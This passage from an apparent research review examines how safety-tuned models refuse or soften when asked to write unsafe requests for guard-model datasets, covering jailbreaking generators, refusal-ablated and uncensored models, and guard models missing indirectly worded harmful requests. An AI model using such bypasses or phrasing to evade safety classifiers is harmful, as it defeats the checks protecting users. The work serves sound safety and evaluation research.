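Two papers describe softening in models' replies to harmful questions. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had a model classify replies as complied, refused or deflected. A deflected reply engages with the question but contains nothing a person could act on. It may answer a safe version of the question, give only general information, or moralise. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes soft refusals, which move to harmless content without declining, from pseudo-compliance, which looks like a full answer but has no usable instructions.

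Both papers define these terms for replies to users. A generator's output is also a reply, to the developer's instruction, so similar evasions probably occur when models write requests. Suppose the instruction asks for a realistic message from someone who wants help tricking an older relative out of their savings. The generator could fail to follow this instruction in at least five ways.

| Form | What the generator writes instead |
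|---|---|
| Steering to a benign version | A question about protecting an older relative from fraud |
| Pretended compliance | A message asking for help with "[a scheme]", with the blank left unfilled |
| Vagueness | A question about how scams work |
| Description in place of a request | A sentence reporting that a user wants to deceive a relative |
| A crude request | An announcement that the writer is a criminal and wants to rob the elderly |

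*Do-Not-Answer*, for example, contains templates with unfilled blanks. Crude requests may have little to do with the generator's reluctance, since it can produce them just by copying the name of the harm from its instruction. Their unsafe label is correct, but few real users would write them.

Softening can almost replace refusal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an experiment on two small models that would answer harmful questions, one of them a refusal-ablated version of Llama 3. The researchers trained the models to reduce the harmfulness detected by probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, without showing the models any examples of refusals. The trained models gave far fewer harmful answers, but they explicitly refused in at most 1 per cent of their replies. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one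 model treated "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

A search for stock apologies would have found almost nothing in those replies. Many were garbled, and the researchers could identify these with simple rules, such as a check for repeated phrases, but they needed another language model to sort the rest. The training method was unusual, so the proportions don't carry over to commercial generators.

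Even a model may misclassify some cases. In a check on 300 replies, Karne's two human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but less well with the judging model (0.60 and 0.63). Most disagreements with the model were over replies that it labeled deflected and the annotators labeled complied. A filter for softened requests could make the same mistake and discard usable ones.

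### Weak training data from reluctant generators

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, suspect that softening makes synthetic data less useful for training. They took four hate-speech datasets from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and Discord, replaced half of each training set with posts from one source at a time, and trained two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the result.

Three of the sources were language models given prompts designed to elicit toxic text: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Two simpler methods reworked toxic posts written by people. Back-translation translated the posts into German and back into English, and paraphrasing used a small model to reword them. The table gives F1 scores on the hateful classes, averaged over the four datasets.

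| Source of the added posts | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Real posts | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Back-translation | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

None of the three language models averaged higher than back-translation or paraphrasing, and adding posts from GPT-4.1 nano was worse than adding nothing. Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise, because ToxiGAN's posts slightly outscored real ones with BERT.

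The averages hide large differences between datasets, and GPT-4o's posts didn't lower scores on all of them. On a dataset that separates hate by target, such as race or religion, BERT's score fell from 34.6 to 29.3 with GPT-4o's posts and to 26.0 with GPT-4.1 nano's. On a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, GPT-4o's posts raised BERT's score from 68.1 to 72.6, and they gave RoBERTa a higher score than any other source, including real posts.

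Li and colleagues write that GPT-4 and Llama 3 remained reluctant to produce explicitly toxic text, or failed to, despite the tailored prompts. The output was fluent but often neutral or diluted. They offer this as a hypothesis for the weak scores. It is reasonable, but their experiments don't separate it from other possible causes. They report toxicity measurements for ToxiGAN and an older method, but not for the language models' posts. The Llama version they link to is a base model, so safety training is a doubtful explanation for its results. A Mistral model they regard as less tightly moderated did somewhat better (45.5 and 47.9), but it also saw five real examples from each class, which may have helped more than the lighter moderation.

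Their own method avoids the problem by having the language model write only neutral posts. Small networks, one for each class of hate speech, write the toxic ones. Training alternates between pushing a network's output away from the neutral posts in meaning and rewarding output that another network misclassifies as real toxic posts. The method still requires real toxic posts to learn from, which a developer covering a new harm category may not have.

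### From refusals to safe completions

Some safety training now deliberately rewards partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. The new training judges the output instead, and the model learns to choose between three kinds of reply:

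- a direct answer, when the question is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when the model cannot safely help even in part.

During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

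$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little, because it is safe but unhelpful. The model can get more by giving whatever part of the answer the policy allows or by offering a useful alternative, since $h$ also includes indirect help.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and found that the replies changed as intended. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, where bare refusals score 1. Unsafe replies also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for the older o3, though those two models differ in more than their safety training.

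How this affects a generator can only be inferred, because the tests covered replies to users, not instructions to write requests. One reason to expect more softening is that the new policy allows only a broad overview of common knowledge in answer to questions about car thieves' methods. A model that has learned to stay general on that subject may also write general requests about it, and it has little incentive to refuse openly.

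The opposite argument is that the policy focuses on output, and most unsafe requests are far less dangerous than their answers. A model that applied the policy accurately would therefore write most requests in full and soften only the few whose own text is hazardous. GPT-5's behaviour in the picture test of Ren and colleagues fits this argument better, since it refused to describe harmful requests far less often than GPT-4.1 did. However, describing a request is easier to justify than composing one, and the two models differ in many other ways. This argument is probably right for most plain requests, provided that the model distinguishes writing a request from answering it. Only a direct comparison could settle this, such as giving the two matched models the same generation instructions.

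There is better evidence that keyword filters are becoming less useful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models seldom apologise when they refuse. A safe completion also need not contain any refusal phrase. Keyword filters will still catch some cases, such as an example from Yuan and colleagues in which GPT-5 apologises before listing safe alternatives. A developer who deletes every output containing an apology could therefore also lose usable requests that follow it.

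Softening also makes the logged yield too high. If a generator openly refuses a fraction $h_c$ of attempts in a category and softens a fraction $d_c$, a filter that catches only the refusals will record a yield of $1-h_c$. The true yield is $1-h_c-d_c$, and softened requests make up $d_c/(1-h_c)$ of the category's records.

Suppose that an older generator refuses 400 of 1,000 attempts and writes 600 usable requests. Its replacement refuses 50, softens 350 and also writes 600 usable requests. The logged yield would rise from 60 to 95 per cent, but the 350 additional requests would all be softened ones, making up about 37 per cent of the new dataset.

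### Which requests guard models miss

If refusals and softening distort the training data of guard models, they might affect which requests those models miss. Karne measured this using 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Claude models rewrote the requests so that each had three versions. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it outright, often with the malicious intent. Two Claude models checked that every version asked for the same thing in the same detail. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 requests and judged that the meaning had survived in 97 and 100 per cent of them.

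Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect versions, 71 in their direct versions and 12 in their blunt ones.

The indirect versions soften only the wording, and the user still wants the same harmful help. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more gently. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful.

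Four guard models then classified the same requests. Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. All four caught more of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. With indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26 per cent of the refused requests and 4 per cent of the answered ones. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 63 and 55 per cent respectively.

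Topic could explain this difference, if Gemma answered the milder categories and the guards concentrated on the severe ones. Karne therefore repeated the comparison within each category, using only the indirect versions. The last column shows the guards' catch rate on refused requests divided by their catch rate on answered requests, pooled over the four guards.

| Category | Requests | Share answered | Refused-to-answered detection ratio |
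|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 1.54 |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42% | 1.27 |
| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50% | 1.78 |
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 1.88 |
| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52% | 1.84 |
| Cyber | 37 | 57% | 1.18 |
| Other | 21 | 57% | 1.13 |
| Fraud and non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 1.27 |

The ratio is above one in every category, so differences between these broad topics can't explain the whole result. When the guards are considered separately, four of the 32 combinations of guard and category have a ratio below one, mostly in small groups or by a small margin.

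Karne found that guard models do best on the requests that models refuse. The simplest form of the hypothesis that refusals leave gaps in guards' training data predicts the opposite. If safety-tuned generators had declined to write certain requests, guards would have seen few examples of them and should do worst on the requests that models refuse. The categories don't clearly support the hypothesis either, since Gemma was most reluctant about sexual content but the detection ratio there is middling.

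The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the experiment didn't examine the guards' training data. Gemma's refusals may differ from those of whatever models helped write that data. A guard also starts as a language model that has already learned what blunt words for violence or fraud mean, so it may need few examples to catch them.

Karne's explanation is that assistants and guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests, then added that difference while the guard read other indirect requests that Gemma had answered. With the text unchanged, the share flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent. An adjustment derived entirely from harmless requests raised it to 96 per cent, so much of the effect came from bluntness itself. Karne tested only one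 guard, however, and the method may not fully separate bluntness from harmfulness.

### What happens when a kind of request is missing

In a second set of experiments, Karne left a style of wording out of a guard's training examples and measured what the guard then missed. Karne fine-tuned the guard, Qwen3Guard, on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. The table shows how the results changed with the training data.

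| Harmful training requests | Harmless training requests | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary, plus lookalikes | 4% | 0.0% | 33% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
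| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, plus lookalikes | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |

Only 14 of the 647 original requests had indirect wording, so a guard trained on the originals had hardly any examples of indirect unsafe requests. Karne repeated each of the 450 originals three times to make 1,350 examples, and the guard trained on them caught 42 per cent of the test requests. A guard trained on three different wordings of each request, with the same number of examples and the same topics, caught 98 per cent. This is strong evidence that repeating records doesn't replace missing variety.

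It also shows that a guard can have a serious weakness even when its training data covers every intended topic. The data in this case lacked indirect wording, though, whereas a safety-tuned generator seems more likely to avoid blunt requests. If the generator changes only the wording and keeps the intent, its output could even improve a guard trained on too little indirect language. A request whose intent has become harmless doesn't have that benefit, and a developer can't easily tell the two apart from gentle wording alone.

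The effect of a softened request depends partly on its label. Many pipelines keep the instruction's "unsafe" label even when the request has been softened. In Karne's closest comparable result, a guard whose training data had indirect wording only in harmful requests flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests with indirect wording, apparently because it had learned to treat indirectness as a warning sign. Those training requests were correctly labelled as harmful, and the false alarms would probably have been worse if the labels had been wrong.

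A careful annotator would instead mark the softened request as safe, but a correct label can also harm the trained model. Karne added 1,350 lookalikes (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. Like softened requests, they touch on harmful topics in indirect language. The guard trained on the original wording then caught only 4 per cent of the answered indirect requests, far fewer than before any extra training, because it had learned to treat the indirect style as a sign of safety.

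Training the guard on both styles under both labels largely prevented this collapse. With three wordings of harmful and harmless requests, the lookalikes did not reduce detection on Karne's own test, but they cancelled the whole improvement on the 24 other test sets, where recall returned to 44 per cent. When Karne added lookalikes to the ordinary prompts, they made up half of the harmless examples, so the effect would presumably be smaller in a dataset with a few softened requests.

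### Removing a whole category

None of these experiments removed a category of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers removed whole categories of harmless requests from the synthetic data used to train guard models. This mainly tests whether a guard begins to flag innocent requests of a kind it hasn't seen, and does not test whether it can recognise an unfamiliar harm.

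A gap among the harmless examples can still cause a guard to miss harmful requests. In one version of the fine-tuning, Karne's only harmless examples were requests containing violent or criminal words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The guard then gave between 7 and 11 per cent of ordinary prompts a score close to the maximum. Karne had to raise its threshold to 0.9995 to keep false alarms at 1 per cent, and it caught only 40 per cent of the answered indirect requests, compared with 89 per cent when the harmless examples were ordinary prompts in three wordings.

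Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from assistant training about excluded harm categories in *From Constitutions to Control*. They fine-tuned three open models on replies to harmful requests, leaving some categories out of the training. They chose the training replies using a scoring formula with an adjustable weight on helpfulness. As they raised the weight, the models became more helpful and more harmful, including in the excluded categories.

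This suggests that a change in how readily an assistant helps can spread to topics missing from its training data. All three models had been through general training before the experiment, though, so the excluded categories were probably not new to them. Training to refuse may not spread in the same way to a guard with no examples of a harm, because the guard must first recognise that harm, which is a different task from becoming more or less willing to help.

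A direct test would train two guards on datasets of equal size, one without any self-harm requests, and compare how many human-written self-harm requests each one caught. A third guard, trained with an equally large random sample removed instead, would show whether any loss came from the missing category or from having different data. The test would also need to vary how close the missing category is to the remaining ones. A guard trained on fraud would probably recognise many requests about identity theft without having seen one, but its training would help less with requests about eating disorders. Without such results, how much an empty category weakens a guard is largely a matter of judgement.

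The test requests would have to come from somewhere other than the generator that refuses. Karne's benchmark began with 714 requests, and the Claude models refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly about biology. Another 38 dropped out for other reasons, such as versions that differed too little. Total losses ranged from 4 per cent of the requests from a collection called Aegis 2.0 to 16 per cent of those from HarmBench. Karne reports the refusals, so readers can see that the results provide little evidence about biological requests.

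A developer who doesn't keep such a record may never notice the gap. If one generator writes both the training and the test requests, the same kinds will be missing from both, and the guard will score higher than it should. Scores are also distorted when softened requests in a test set keep the "unsafe" label, because a guard that correctly lets them through loses points and one that flags anything near a sensitive topic gains them.

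## Prompting a safety-tuned model to write the requests

If a generator refuses, a developer can keep the model and change the instruction. The developer can state the true purpose, for example that the requests will test a guard model, and leave the generator free to refuse. Or the developer can use a jailbreak, which aims to get the requests even if the model would otherwise refuse.

A model cannot check whether a stated purpose is true, so an honest explanation and a jailbreak can have the same wording. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for strategies that get chatbots to give unethical medical help, and five of the seven they found present the request as academic or research work. Providers therefore have good reason to train models to distrust such explanations, which may make honest ones less effective too. Still, writing a request is usually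 less dangerous than answering it, so a provider could reasonably let an explanation count for more when the model is asked only to write the request.

### Stating the purpose

*The Safety Operator* needed 300 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. It started with the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write the other 200. It told Claude that the new pairs were for a benchmark of alignment and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), and it set a quota for each category: 23 per cent for fraud, 15 for cybercrime, 14 for physical harm and weapons, 13 for financial crime, 8 each for harassment and adult content, 7 for other illegal acts, 5 for drugs and chemicals, 4 for privacy and 3 for self-harm.

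The researchers present these quotas as following JailbreakBench's harm categories and do not attribute them to refusals. They requested six self-harm pairs. They mention using Gemini 3.1 Pro for "analysis and resampling", so they may have replaced some pairs, but they give no number or reason. They later sorted all 300 pairs into categories by keyword. The table has no row for self-harm, so any such pairs that remain must be under other headings.

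The instruction also required each prompt to be 12 to 14 words long and phrased as a direct command. The researchers tried all 300 harmful prompts several times on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model with a one-sentence safety instruction, and it never complied with 223 of them. The blunt phrasing may be one reason, since models in Karne's experiments refused blunt requests most readily. A guard model trained only on prompts like these would get few examples of indirect wording, because of the developer's instruction rather than the generator's tendency to refuse.

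Other developers have asked openly for unsafe requests, sometimes explaining why. Padhi and colleagues asked Mixtral for plain harmful requests that a model should refuse, and gave no reason. When they asked for those requests to be rewritten in disguised form, they said the purpose was to help researchers find and fix weaknesses in language models. To get harmless requests that look dangerous, they described a researcher teaching a model to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* used requests from GPT-4 and Gemini, which were asked for ones likely to trigger refusals under standard safety policies. The two models' outputs were mixed, so the dataset doesn't show whether one model supplied most of a category.

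These projects show that safety-tuned models will write at least some unsafe requests when a developer asks openly. It's unclear how much the explanation helps, because none of the projects reports yields for the same instruction with and without it, though that comparison would be easy to run.

### Keeping only what other models refuse

*JMedEthicBench* tests whether models uphold medical ethics in Japanese. Liu and colleagues took 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, on subjects such as informed consent and conflicts of interest, and had five models write 10 questions each that violate each guideline. The models were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The paper attributes the questions to "prompt engineering", but its account of this step doesn't make clear whether the instruction told the models what the questions were for. Jailbreak strategies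 were used only at a later stage.

If five models each wrote 10 questions per guideline for 67 guidelines, they would produce 3,350 questions, which is exactly the number collected. Either no model refused or the researchers retried until they had a full set.

They then put every question to five other models, searched the responses for Japanese refusal phrases, and kept only the questions that at least two models refused. This left 1,935 questions, or 58 per cent. The filter therefore selected for requests that models already refuse.

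Some of the 1,415 discarded questions were probably harmless, and removing those was the point of the filter. But it also removed any harmful question that at least four of the five models answered. Those are the questions on which current safeguards fail, so they are among the most useful ones for a test or a training set. If each of the five models refuses a question with probability $p$, independently of the others, the question survives with probability

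$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

Suppose that models refuse one kind of harmful question 60 per cent of the time and another kind 20 per cent of the time. About 91 per cent of the first kind would stay in the pool, but only 26 per cent of the second. If the pool began with equal numbers of each, it would end with about three and a half times as many of the first kind as of the second. Real models tend to refuse the same questions, which would change these figures but not the direction of the bias.

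The filter removes requests that models will answer, in addition to those already missing because the generator refused to write them. The two biases therefore do not cancel out, and the dataset keeps only requests that one model will write and others will refuse.

The search for refusal phrases narrows the range of questions further. If the models answered a dangerous question with careful, partial advice and no apology, the filter would count those answers as compliance and discard the question. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to select the questions and were also among the 22 models tested, which may have improved their scores. Any advantage may be small, because the final test used conversations built around the questions rather than the questions alone.

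The paper mentions generator refusals only in its account of how the researchers built these conversations. They told four models to act as jailbreak assistants and gave each model every combination of the 1,935 questions and seven strategies, for a total of 54,180 attempts. After removing failures, they had "over 52,000" conversations by one count and "approximately 50,000" by another, a loss of roughly 4 to 8 per cent. This low rate combines refusals with network errors, and medical ethics is a milder subject than weapons or child exploitation. The final test set has five conversations for every pairing of guideline and strategy, so it doesn't show where the failures occurred.

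### What a jailbreak adds

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a guard model small enough to run on a phone. They started with an existing labelled dataset, WildGuardMix, but considered its harmful requests too uniform to train a small model well. They therefore had a safety-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters write 100,000 more, and included examples from the dataset in the instruction.

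Gemma produced something other than a refusal in 13.02 per cent of attempts without a jailbreak and in 96.81 per cent with one (measured over 10,000 samples). Collecting 100,000 outputs that aren't refusals would take about 770,000 attempts at the lower rate and 103,000 at the higher one. A different published jailbreak achieved only 10.42 per cent, worse than the plain instruction, so a developer can't assume that a technique reported to work on one model will work on another.

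With a model this small, the extra attempts would probably be practical. The stronger argument for the jailbreak is that it limits how much refusals can change the mix of requests. If a generator refuses an average share $R$ of attempts, refusals can change the mix by at most $R$, measured by total variation distance. The change reaches that limit when the generator always refuses some kinds of request and never refuses the rest. For Gemma, the limit was about 87 per cent without the jailbreak and 3 per cent with it. The actual change without the jailbreak may have been far smaller, but the results don't rule out a large one.

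This limit covers only hard refusals. Lee and colleagues measured success by searching the outputs for refusal phrases, so a vague, harmless or garbled output counted as a success. The 96.81 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many requests were usable, how realistic they were or how well they covered the harm categories. The instruction named no category, so the mix depended on the model and the examples. Of 16 sample requests in the paper, about half demean or stereotype groups of people and none concerns self-harm. Sixteen chosen samples can't establish the proportions in 100,000, but they give no sign of balanced coverage.

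Lee and colleagues also grouped similar requests into clusters and found that the number of clusters rose from 65 to 332 when they added the synthetic requests. They take this as evidence of greater diversity, which is plausible, but the enlarged dataset also had far more requests to group. The method forms clusters where many texts lie close together, so a batch of near-copies can become its own cluster. The researchers suspect some redundancy, because each further batch of synthetic requests improved the guard model less than the one before.

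### Effects on the guard model

The main measure of the guard model's performance was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Lowering the guard's threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect guard scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores close to the share of harmful texts in the test set.

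The synthetic data raised average AUPRC over four test sets from 0.796 to 0.836. Nearly all of the gain came from two sets that contain only requests. AUPRC rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It barely changed on the two sets that pair requests with replies.

The new requests may not account for all of the improvement. Each one entered the training data three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful reply and once with no reply. When Lee and colleagues left out the copies with no reply, the average fell to 0.763, lower than with no synthetic data. Some of the benefit probably came from training on requests without replies. A much simpler method, which swaps, inserts and deletes words in existing examples, reached 0.816, about half of the full gain, without a generator.

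The guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled all the synthetic examples. This reduced one danger of softening, because a request that had become harmless could be labelled safe instead of keeping the unsafe label implied by the instruction. One of the 16 samples, a story idea about the misuse of AI that calls for ethical rules, received a harmfulness score of 0.002 out of 1. But the small guard also learned Llama Guard 3's mistakes, and Karne found that Llama Guard 3 misses most harmful requests with indirect wording.

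### Whether the choice of generator mattered

Lee and colleagues repeated the training with requests from five other generators. Of the six generators, four were safety-tuned, one was a base model, and one was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 adversarial prompts. The table gives averages over the four test sets and three training runs.

| Source of synthetic requests | Type | F1 | AUPRC |
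|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 1.1 (2B) | Safety-tuned | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | Safety-tuned | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Mistral 0.3 (7B) | Safety-tuned | 0.734 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Safety-tuned | 0.735 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Base | 0.735 | 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Fine-tuned to comply | 0.739 | 0.821 |

The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.01 between generators. The standard deviation between training runs for a single generator was between 0.004 and 0.016, so the ranking by F1 means very little. Even the gain in F1 over training without synthetic data is small.

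The generators differ slightly more in AUPRC. Gemma, the smallest, is clearly ahead, mostly because of the results on ToxicChat, and the base model comes last. Neither measure suggests that a developer would have gained accuracy by switching to a base model or to one fine-tuned to comply.

Every generator received the same jailbreak. If it worked on the others as well as it did on Gemma, the comparison shows that generators performed about equally well once the jailbreak had removed most refusals. It doesn't show that a safety-tuned model given a plain instruction would have matched them. Lee and colleagues could have tested that by training a guard on an equal number of requests that Gemma wrote without the jailbreak, but they don't report doing so. Averages over broad test sets could also hide a serious weakness in a single harm category.

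For a general-purpose guard model, then, the type of generator probably matters less than getting past the refusals and labelling the results well. The experiment offers little guidance for a dataset that must cover particular categories.

### Costs and risks

Six of the 16 sample requests end with a remark on why the request is harmful or offensive. Real users don't annotate their own requests like this. The remarks may come from Gemma's safety training, the jailbreak or the wording of the instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate these. A guard model could learn to treat the remark as a sign of harm, which would help it on similar synthetic requests but not on real ones. The remarks would be easy to delete, but a filter that searches for refusal phrases might miss them. Openly stated instructions can also impose a style, as with the short commands in *The Safety Operator*, but the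 developer chooses that style and can vary it.

A jailbreak also depends on a flaw that the provider may repair. Lee and colleagues attribute theirs to a weakness in how developers train models to refuse. They used an open model, and a downloaded copy doesn't change, so they could return to the same generator later. With a hosted model, the provider could repair the flaw halfway through a project. The categories generated afterwards would then have lower yields than those generated before, and nothing in the finished dataset would show where the change happened. Honest explanations can also lose their effect after an update, but a provider has less reason to work against them.

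Providers' terms of use deserve more attention than these papers give them. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* notes that its researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini subject to the providers' terms, but doesn't discuss what those terms required. The ethics statement in *JMedEthicBench* says that all the models tested came from public repositories and that the researchers followed their licences. That statement can't be complete, because the tests included commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5.

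Terms change, so a developer needs to read the version in force when generation begins. The most important things to check are whether the terms allow deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, including for research, and whether they allow customers to train other models on the output. A developer who uses a jailbreak needs to check both, and one who states the purpose openly still needs to check the second. Written permission from the provider would be the safest way to settle either question.

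Publishing the method is harder to handle when it is a jailbreak. Lee and colleagues released their code, guard model and synthetic dataset, and their paper prints the jailbreak in full. Their ethics statement covers cost, access and environmental impact but not the release of a working bypass. The added danger was probably small, because the generator was a weak open model and earlier work had described a similar technique. The dataset may be more sensitive than the jailbreak, since it is designed to pair every request with a reply from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

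Publishing the exact instruction would be riskier with a capable hosted model. Other researchers need it to repeat the work or judge how it shaped the requests, but attackers could use it until the provider fixed the flaw. A developer could tell the provider first and publish only the yields in the meantime, though this would make the dataset harder to check. An instruction that states its purpose openly rarely creates this conflict, and *The Safety Operator* prints its own almost in full.

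## Generators that do not refuse

A developer can change the generator instead of the instruction, using a model that rarely or never refuses to write unsafe requests. Such models include base models, helpful-only models kept inside laboratories, models fine-tuned to comply, and refusal-ablated models. They differ in who can use them, how well they write and how much harm they could do if misused.

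A generator that never refuses can still produce an incomplete dataset. It can write requests that are repetitive, unrealistic or harmless, and it will miss any kind of harm that neither its instructions nor its training data describe.

### Base models

A base model has not been trained to refuse, so a developer who uses one has no refusal training to undo. Companies that release open models often publish the base version alongside the assistant, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Companies that offer models only as an online service generally provide just the safety-tuned assistant, so a developer who wants a base model usually has to run an open one.

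Base models are hard to control. They continue text, and may not follow an instruction to write ten requests about tax fraud. The developer can give the model a list of such requests and sample many continuations, but these may drift to another subject, break off or turn into answers. A one-line prompt was enough for Perez and colleagues because they did not need a fixed number of questions in each category. Poor control may also explain Bloom's low success rate with hate speech in *ToxiLab*, if the version tested was a base model.

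These failures can skew a dataset much as refusals do. A base model probably writes best about subjects that were common in its training text, so its yield may be high for online abuse and low for a narrow kind of financial crime. Recent web pages also contain many chatbot refusals, which a base model may occasionally imitate.

A base model may produce more varied text, because it learned from the writing of a great many people and was not trained towards a single assistant's style. The evidence for this is weak. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of generators, the base model had the lowest AUPRC by a small margin, though their jailbreak may not have suited a model that only continues text.

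Base models add relatively little risk. They will continue harmful text, but getting a useful answer from one takes more skill than asking an assistant. If the model is already public, a developer who uses it gives attackers nothing new.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model should in principle be the best generator. It can follow long instructions as well as a commercial assistant, and the developer doesn't need a jailbreak that might leave traces in the requests. Such a model would clearly be useful to a laboratory that generates training data for its own guard models, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers.

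Outsiders have little evidence about how well this works, because laboratories usually don't share their helpful-only models. If a laboratory publishes a dataset made with one, other researchers can read the requests but can't repeat the generation or measure the yields.

A helpful-only model may also have gaps. A laboratory might have filtered some dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or the examples used to teach instruction-following might include cautious replies. The model would then write weak requests in those areas without refusing. Logging yields by category and reading a sample from each are still worthwhile.

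A stolen copy of a helpful-only model probably poses the greatest risk, because such a model can combine the abilities of a leading assistant with a willingness to answer almost anything. A laboratory can reduce this risk by letting the dataset team submit instructions through an internal service, without giving them the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### Models fine-tuned to comply

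Developers outside the laboratories can fine-tune a model on examples of compliance, or download one that somebody else has fine-tuned. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built *SALAD-Bench*, a safety benchmark with 66 categories of harm. They write that safety training made it hard to get harmful questions from GPT models, so they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few hundred harmful questions and answers.

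The fine-tuned model wrote 15,433 of the 21,318 questions in the benchmark's base set, or 72 per cent. The other 5,885 came from existing public datasets. The benchmark needed at least 13,200 questions to have 200 in every category, so the public questions alone could not have filled it.

Four of the researchers checked a sample of 458 questions and judged 96.7 per cent of them unsafe, as intended. The sample came from the whole base set, including the public questions, after an automatic filter had removed questions that seemed harmless. The figure therefore describes the finished benchmark and doesn't show how often the fine-tuned model produced a usable question.

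Li and colleagues also told the fine-tuned model in its prompt that it could generate any content. Its compliance may therefore have come partly from the prompt, and the results don't separate this effect from that of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a hosted model leaves the developer dependent on the provider. The provider can reject the training examples, restrict the resulting model or withdraw it, and its terms may forbid this use. A developer who downloads and fine-tunes an open model avoids this dependence but is responsible for securing the altered copy.

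The Dolphin models are a popular ready-made choice. They are fine-tuned versions of open models such as Mistral and Llama, and their makers present them as uncensored. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter Dolphin version of Llama 3.1 to generate training data for the DuoGuard family of guard models. They chose it because it would write harmful requests in several languages.

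The researchers began with about 2.06 million labelled seeds from public datasets, 81 per cent of them in English. For each seed, the generator wrote eight new texts meant to keep the seed's label. The current version of the guard then classified these texts. The researchers added the ones it got wrong to its training data and trained the generator to write more like them. Only 13 per cent of the synthetic data from the first round was in English, and the guard improved substantially in French, German and Spanish.

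The finished guard, with half a billion parameters, reached an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English test sets, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, which is 16 times larger. The two guards were trained on different data, so these scores don't show whether an uncensored generator helped. The change in languages suggests that the generator mainly corrected an imbalance unrelated to refusals.

A generator rewarded for fooling a guard can learn to write harmless requests that are labelled unsafe. If it turns an unsafe seed into a harmless request, the guard will correctly classify the request as safe, but the pipeline will count this as an error and reward the generator, because the new text keeps the seed's unsafe label. The mislabelled request then enters the training data. Deng and colleagues describe filtering and self-judgement steps meant to keep their process stable.

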